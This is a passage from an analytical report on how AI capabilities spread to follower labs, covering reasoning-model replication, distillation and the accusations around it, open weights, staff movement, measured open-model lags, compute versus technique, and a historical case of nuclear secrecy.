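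DeepSeek still did not publish the training data, Scientific American reported. A critic complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text described the data in a single sentence. The supplement gives much more detail, but a description of 26,000 questions isn't enough to check whether some of them resembled the tests. Withholding the questions had stopped holding back competitors long before, however. The survey lists 16 public datasets for this kind of training, several of them larger than DeepSeek's, that all appeared within about 100 days of R1.

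### From novelty to routine

By the time of the survey, researchers were using verifiable rewards for tasks well beyond mathematics, such as repairing software, translating text and predicting the products of chemical reactions. In September 2025, a researcher named Sun told Scientific American that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have taken some inspiration from R1. This is one person's impression, and "inspiration" is a loose test, but it fits the number of companies and universities in the survey.

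By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was a standard stage in training reasoning models. Most of the field adopted it within roughly eight months of R1's release, somewhat faster than translation researchers had switched to the transformer. Adoption took about 19 months if counted from DeepSeek's first paper on GRPO.

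## Spread through model outputs, downloadable weights and staff

Besides learning from papers and code, a follower can train on answers from the leader's model, download the model or hire the leader's staff. Training on answers can be very fast, and it can provide an ability even if the follower hasn't mastered the method that produced it.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. In the original version, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible output. A language model asked to continue "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, and the student would learn both numbers. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's text, so their student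 learns that the next word was "Canberra". If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, training reduces one of these errors:

- with full probabilities: −Σ p(token) × log q(token), added up over every possible next token
- with text only: −log q(the token the teacher wrote)

Training on the text alone is noisier. But if the teacher picks words at random according to its probabilities, it will write "Sydney" about 8% of the time, so a student trained on enough answers learns much the same thing.

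Distillation avoids the hardest part of reinforcement learning because the student model doesn't have to find correct solutions. It trains on the teacher model's finished solutions, which give it a target for every token instead of one score for the whole answer. The student's developer doesn't need to know how the teacher learned to solve the problem, but when the teacher improves, the developer has to collect new answers or learn the method to keep up.

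DeepSeek demonstrated this on the day it released R1. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists the scores:

| Model | Total weights | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
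| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME with a twentieth of the weights. The same Qwen model had reached only 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone. On GPQA, a four-option test, the smallest student scored only nine points above guessing. It kept most of R1's score on MATH but barely a third of its score on the AIME, so an easy test can make a small copy look almost as good as the original.

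### How few examples it takes

By mid-February 2025, less than a month after R1's release, outsiders had shown that far fewer than 800,000 examples were enough. A public collaboration called OpenThoughts released 114,000 worked solutions from R1, and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on them scored about 66% on the AIME.

Two other teams used a tiny fraction of that. The s1 project, led from Stanford University, fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 examples, which took under half an hour on 16 GPUs. Its first version used answers from Google's Gemini, and a revised version used R1's. LIMO, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used 817 solutions selected from the output of R1 and other models. Both reached about 57% on the AIME, although s1 also had to make its model keep working when it was about to stop.

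These scores come from different testers, but they suggest that the first thousand examples bring most of the gain. The LIMO team argued that the base model already knew the mathematics and that the examples mainly taught it to use what it knew. That fits the earlier evidence that Qwen was unusually well prepared for reasoning. A developer starting from a weaker base model would probably need more examples or gain less.

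### What distillation is worth

Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without distillation. For the Qwen models distilled from R1, the answer was several times as much on GPQA and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. DeepSeek fine-tuned these models on ordinary text generated by R1. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had used R1's full output probabilities, which outsiders normally can't see, so the result is more relevant to outside distillers than Epoch AI supposed.

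A difference that large between two tests suggests neither measures general ability well. Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence, which it called "shoddy". Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as much text. Other improvements contributed too, so distillation reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

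Epoch AI guessed that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute could narrow the gap with distillation but probably not close it. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

The student's developer probably also needs to do its own reinforcement learning to make the model reason well in many settings. The teacher can help by grading answers, and those grades can serve as the rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude models to grade answers. A follower that trains this way is learning to run reinforcement learning itself, while paying to use the leader's model as the grader.

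### The dispute over Chinese developers

Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and academics distill other people's models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distill a model against its owner's terms.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, says Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

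| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | no figure; bought other users' exchanges |

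Anthropic based these figures on its own records, which outsiders can't check. It competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in the result. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, they far exceed what distillation seems to require. R1's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax alone could have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

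In a memo of 23 April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, PBS (2026) reported. He wrote that the resulting models did not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He also objected that distilled models can look comparable on selected tests and sell for much less, according to ASIS International.

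A day before the memo, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation but argued that several other factors were at least as important to the companies' progress, including real innovation by Chinese researchers, hacking, and theft by insiders.

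In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA took nearly the opposite view in a joint advisory. It named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The advisory alleged that one of them, Moonshot, had distilled 18 American models.

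A list of teacher models shows that a company used distillation widely, but not how good its models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could easily do. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions against these companies, conceded in May that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any of them. The agencies may have secret evidence, but Toner's view seems safer given what is public.

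### What the accused replied

None of the three companies named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied in July that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻).

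The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but a late round of fine-tuning on those answers remains possible, since s1's fine-tuning took less than half an hour. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether Moonshot used Fable. It describes Moonshot collecting answers mostly from Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models, and the only attempt it reports on Fable was Zhipu's. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also noted the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

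The Chinese government responded to the September advisory within a day. Its Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had already made the counter-accusation that American companies were training on Chinese models' outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

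On 30 September OpenAI joined in with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, going back to early July, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked parts of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

### When answers become available, and whether the leader can stop it

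Distillation becomes possible as soon as outsiders can use the model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Followers can therefore start collecting answers before most people recognize what a new model can do.

A leading company can prevent distillation by not offering its model to the public. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it restricts to selected customers. But most companies need the revenue from general access, so they try to detect and block distillers. After Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group.

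Stronger protection on one model can also lead followers to learn from another. Anthropic reported that Zhipu stopped trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. A company can therefore protect an ability that only its own model has, but once several companies' models have it, followers can learn it from the least protected one.

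Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That can only apply to future models, because a distilled model keeps what it has already learned.

### What downloadable weights reveal

A weights file is useless without instructions for running it, so developers of open-weight models also publish the network's design. Anyone can then see the number and size of the layers, how the attention works and how the model divides text into tokens.

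Two of DeepSeek's inventions show which techniques a company reveals when it releases a model's weights. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed version of the keys and values that attention uses. Any program that runs the model has to do this compression, so DeepSeek could not have kept the technique secret after releasing the weights. GRPO is used only during training. It affects the weights, but nobody could tell from them that DeepSeek had used GRPO rather than PPO, so outsiders know about it because DeepSeek published it.

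Outsiders also can't tell from the file how much the training cost, because that depends partly on the number of training tokens, which they know only if the developer discloses it. The file doesn't contain the training data, rewards, learning rates or failed experiments either, so imitators who had R1's weights from the first day still spent months working out how it was trained.

Someone who only wants a model's abilities doesn't need to know how it was trained. With the weights, a developer can run the model, fine-tune it for a new purpose or use it to train another model, with access to its full output probabilities and no risk that the provider will ban them. A developer whose hardware can hold the model can start within hours of its release. The original developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

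A leading company can keep its next model closed, and companies have moved both toward and away from open release. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has become less enthusiastic about open release. But a leading company can't control what others release. Just Security cites a study of Chinese AI which argues that abilities a few laboratories extracted from American models are reaching others through open weights and published designs. If so, a company can benefit from the answers of a model such as Claude without ever sending it a request.

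### Ideas that travel with people

The people who trained a model have much of the know-how that its weights file lacks. Toner told senators that a valuable training secret may take only one or a few sentences to explain, and that researchers often take such secrets to a new employer. Epoch AI also lists gossip between researchers as a way ideas spread.

People can pass on an idea in conversation before it is public. Hiring usually takes weeks or months but passes on more, because a new colleague can help when a training run fails. Cottier thought replicating GPT-3 required two years of experience, which a company could get by hiring one or two people. Anthropic, founded partly by people who had built GPT-3, is probably the clearest example of experience moving between companies.

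When researchers change jobs, the leading laboratories may gain as many ideas as they lose. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, but also from universities to the richest laboratories. It puts typical pay for a junior researcher at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

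Employers' legal power to stop staff from taking ideas to rivals depends on where they are. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce almost all non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave for a rival at once. Trade-secret law still forbids them from taking documents or revealing confidential methods, but they will remember which approaches failed, and a court can do little about that. Chinese employers can hold some staff to non-compete agreements for up to two years if they pay compensation. Even a six-month agreement could outlast the advantage from an idea like o1's, which rivals matched in about four months.

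Companies have more control over conference talks, because they can decide what their staff present. Academics have less reason to hold back. In their 2025 talk, for instance, Zeng and colleagues gave a warning about fine-tuning that might have saved another team weeks of failed experiments.

Some transfers are theft. Toner described an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. There is no public evidence in either case that a rival used the material to build a better model.

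In January 2026, a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips, not training methods, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly stolen ideas spread. Ding copied the material in 2022 and 2023, more than two years before the verdict. Prosecution may discourage other thieves, but at that speed it can't stop an idea from spreading once it has been stolen.

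## How far followers lag and how much of the lag is compute

A follower may learn from papers, model outputs, downloaded weights and new staff all at once, so outsiders can rarely measure how long any one route takes. They can more easily measure the overall lag, which is the time between the leaders reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. In 2026 the best open-weight models were between two and ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test and on what counted as catching up. It is harder to establish how much of that lag comes from a shortage of compute.

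### How to calculate a lag

The calculation needs many models' scores on the same test and the models' release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) works through the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale.

1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.
2. The first public closed model to score at least 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026.
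3. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days later.

The lag at release was therefore 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's service on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that day, the lag was only 52 days.

The choice of date also affects the average lag. If each new open leader arrives L days behind and stays the leader for T days, the average lag over time is L + T/2. With L = 64 and T = 60, that is 94 days, about 47% longer than the lag at release.

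By Raschka's figures, the lag of other models at release ranges from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 175 days for Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

### Current figures

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall on this index by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

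Lags tend to be longer on specific skills. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can hack computer systems, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind in July 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a figure for the lag on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

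| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general ability, at release | about 2–6 months |

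### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a rule that is generous to open models. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model so far and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI randomly resamples its test results many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats the leading one in at least 5% of these trials.

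The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 153.7 in December 2025. That score falls within Kimi K2.6's range, so Kimi K2.6 could easily be the better model despite its lower estimate. When Epoch AI required an open model's estimate to be higher to count as having caught up, the average lag rose to six months.

A rough check also favours the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

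Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests. Across 17 tests, open models in 2026 lagged by about four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Some of that difference may come from the testing itself, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and hosting faults can lower a model's score. But practical experience also suggests that test scores can overstate how close open models are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

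The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, and Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then used a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long exercises, so it treats the second comparison as weaker evidence.

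Barry's figure for GLM-5.3, the next version, may be longer partly because of the starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open model with closed models from six to seven months before October. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so it probably lagged by no more than about five months at release.

### Is the lag shrinking?

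Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast with each new generation of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model in each. Open models took well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did in July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

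Three intervals are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which models and tests Cloutier and colleagues chose. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to match it. They counted o1-preview as matched only when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025. Raschka's index counts the original R1 as a match, which gives an interval of 130 days from the same starting date.

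The other measurements differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months to four, while AISI's range fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. On the 17 public and private tests, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

The gap in ability can also stay constant or grow while the lag shrinks, if the leaders are improving faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading companies released a model every 213 days in the first era and every 51 days in the third. At the recent rate, a follower 4.8 months behind is about three releases behind.

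### Why a model's lag is not an idea's lag

A group may understand an idea long before it has a model that matches the leader's, as most of OpenAI's rivals did with GPT-3. A follower can also use distillation to match a leader's scores without learning the method.

Published lags also compare followers only with models that the leaders chose to release. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate a 114-day delay for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the related model Mythos in mid-February. Followers hold models back too, so:

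lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a follower releases its model four months after the leader does, and the leader held its finished model for 114 days while the follower held its own for one month, then the follower finished almost seven months after the leader.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived, citing Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. "Similarly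 capable" is a loose standard, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu. But if the comparison is roughly right, Zhipu caught up in about five months, even though Mythos Preview was not generally available.

A follower may also have the idea and the chips but lack users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on their customers' feedback. A rival that knew the method could still have too few customers to do it well.

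### Separating compute from everything else

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

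ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Training compute, c, is estimated from the numbers of weights and training tokens. The other terms are:

- δ, the average improvement among all developers since the first period, at equal compute
- ν, how much better or worse a particular company's models do than those of small developers, at equal compute
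- ε, whatever is left over for the individual model

β₀ is a constant. The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would rise to about 69%.

Mertens and colleagues also converted the other terms into equivalent compute. By late 2024, δ was 0.692. Dividing by β gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one in late 2024. They call this shared progress because it covers improvements that spread across the field.

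The same conversion gives the company effect, which they call "secret sauce". DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of its developer's range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

### Compute at the top, efficiency lower down

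Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, company effects explain about 14%, and nearly half is specific to individual models. But Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the best models' performance to compute, 77% for the early leader and 88% for the later one.

The table gives their breakdown of two changes, in the units of the equation's left side. The first change is from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The second is from an early Google model that scored just over 15% to a much smaller Nvidia model that scored about the same.

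| Contribution | Best model: 30.2% → 84.6% | Small model: 16.6% → 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, and that increase alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The Nvidia model used a fiftieth of the Google model's compute, and shared progress and company effects made up the difference in about equal parts. Knowing the right techniques therefore helps a follower most when it wants to reproduce an older level of ability with less compute, while matching the newest model mainly requires more compute.

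### How much weight the study can bear

Developers of the largest closed models rarely disclose their compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Without those models, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model in the data. Compute then contributes 1.5 units, and the total rise in scores, from 30.2% to 73.2%, is about 1.8 units. Compute is still the largest cause, but it no longer accounts for the whole rise.

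The results also depend on using a single value of β for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.467. With that value, the 5,000-fold increase in compute explains about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Shared progress in the same group comes to about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. A sample of 61 is small, but the change in β makes "80 to 90%" look too precise.

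The equation also assumes that a better technique saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It could therefore count part of the benefit of an idea like the transformer, which helps more at larger scale, as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had risen over time and found increases too small to distinguish from chance.

They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because training compute doesn't include the extra compute these models use when answering. This left the most important new idea of the period out of the analysis. When they added the models back, compute explained less of the progress among the top models, though it was still the largest factor.

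The company effect, or "secret sauce," covers anything that makes one company's models do better for their compute, including good data, careful engineering and training on a stronger model's answers. The equation leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Some of these methods may be public, so the name is misleading if it suggests that the study measured secrets. The estimates are also very uncertain for the companies with the most closely guarded methods. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the data can't reliably distinguish OpenAI from a small developer.

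### The tenfold gap

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and finds a way to train equally good models with half the compute. If the follower copies the method, both companies' compute goes twice as far, so the leader still has a tenfold advantage. Copying would close the gap only if it helped the follower much more than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that it does, since leading companies also read the academic literature and can learn from open models.

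Copying also takes time. In Epoch AI's example, even a follower that understood a new idea on the day of the leader's release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader continued to improve. In practice, the follower also needs to run experiments to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them most of the compute that research requires.

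Economists have studied similar effects in other industries. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The estimate doesn't translate directly into AI performance, but it gives no reason to think that borrowed ideas could replace nine tenths of a company's compute.

On this view, followers keep improving but stay behind, because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

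### The case against it

The best evidence against Epoch AI's argument is that the followers have stayed so close. According to the summary site 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was surprised that closed companies' greater compute had not widened their lead since mid-2025.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 after about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, an eleventh as much. It also slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4, which had used perhaps 86 times as much compute. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Moonshot benefited from arriving later. But a tenfold reduction in compute is clearly possible on a broad set of tests, and the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies suggests it isn't especially rare.

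Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough like reasoning models could let a company with less compute compete. Having more compute also doesn't guarantee that a company will catch up quickly. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, up to seven weeks after Fable's release. Moonshot took about as long to match Fable on Raschka's index, with far less compute. Because the two indexes differ, this is only a hint that extra compute doesn't shorten the lag much.

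Both sides may be right, because a permanent tenfold gap can produce a lag of only a few months. Suppose a follower has 1/G of the leader's compute, its compute grows g-fold each year, and better techniques make each unit of compute go e times as far each year. It reaches the leader's present level after:

lag in years = log G / (log g + log e)

The 7.5-fold shared gain took about 19 months, so e is about 3.5 a year. With G = 10 and an assumed fourfold yearly growth in compute, the lag is ten and a half months, close to the figures on private tests. If training on a leader's answers makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the lag falls to five and a half months, close to the figures on public tests. Without compute growth or training on a leader's answers, the lag would be almost two years.

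This calculation assumes that the follower learns every shared technique as soon as the leader does. Compute alone could therefore account for the whole measured lag, even if no ideas were secret. Secrets could still contribute, since a follower that was efficient in other ways could lose a month or two working out a hidden method. We can't tell which of these is happening from the lag between models.

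## Keeping an idea secret after its importance is known

Working out a hidden method might add a month or two to a follower's lag, and a company in the lead may hope to gain more than that by saying less. By the time other groups recognize an idea's importance, though, part of it is usually public. How much secrecy can still achieve depends on what is left to hide:

- *The core idea*, such as the fact that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to reason. It often fits in a sentence.
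- *The details that make it work*, including training settings, data, code and a record of what failed.
- *The next ideas*, which people working on the core idea discover later and which no outsider has seen yet.

OpenAI revealed o1's core idea when it announced the model, but withheld the details. Withholding them probably gained it three months at most. Physicists and cryptographers made similar choices decades earlier, and historians now know what happened to most of those secrets.

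### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei were splitting. Hahn and Strassmann published their result on 6 January 1939. Niels Bohr announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and several American laboratories confirmed it within days.

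A reactor or a bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split nucleus go on to split others. If each split causes k more on average, one split leads to kⁿ splits in the nth round. With k = 0.9 the reaction dies out, and with k = 1.1 there are nearly 14,000 splits in the hundredth round. In early 1939 nobody knew whether k could be greater than 1. Physicists first had to find out how many neutrons each split released.

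Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep Germany from learning how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, and suggested holding back the results. Szilard and Enrico Fermi delayed their own papers. In April the Paris team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had heard about related work in February. On 22 April the team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which made a chain reaction look likely.

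Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. So people outside the original group had recognized the military importance of fission less than four months after Hahn and Strassmann's paper, and it was too late to hide the core idea. By the end of 1939 physicists had published about 100 papers on fission.

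Efforts at secrecy were more successful with the next result. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more easily than fast ones, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite was cheap, and the measurement suggested it would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. By Szilard's account, Fermi found the request absurd but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, took Szilard's side.

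In June 1940 an American journal published the discovery of element 93, and British physicists protested that publishing it would help Germany. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Authors were not legally required to agree, but most did, and many of the papers appeared only in 1946.

Louis Turner at Princeton wrote one of the withheld papers. In May 1940 he reasoned that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, number 94, later called plutonium, that could sustain a chain reaction. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sent the army a report with much the same idea, although he expected the useful element to be number 93. Withholding Turner's paper therefore kept the general idea from Germany for about two months.

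Historians disagree about the effect of withholding Fermi's graphite measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg found that graphite absorbed about twice as many neutrons as Fermi had measured, probably because the German sample contained impurities. The German researchers chose heavy water instead. They got it from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked in 1943. In the usual account, Bothe would have noticed his mistake if he had seen Fermi's number, so the secrecy kept Germany from taking its cheapest route to a reactor.

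The historian Mark Walker disputes this in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had realised that traces of boron could spoil the graphite. According to Walker, army officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost more than Norwegian heavy water. In early 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the project.

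Fermi's measurement might still have changed that calculation by showing the army that purer graphite was worth paying for. So the secrecy may well have delayed a German reactor. It probably did much less to prevent a German bomb, since the United States spent about $2 billion on its bomb and Germany never attempted anything on that scale.

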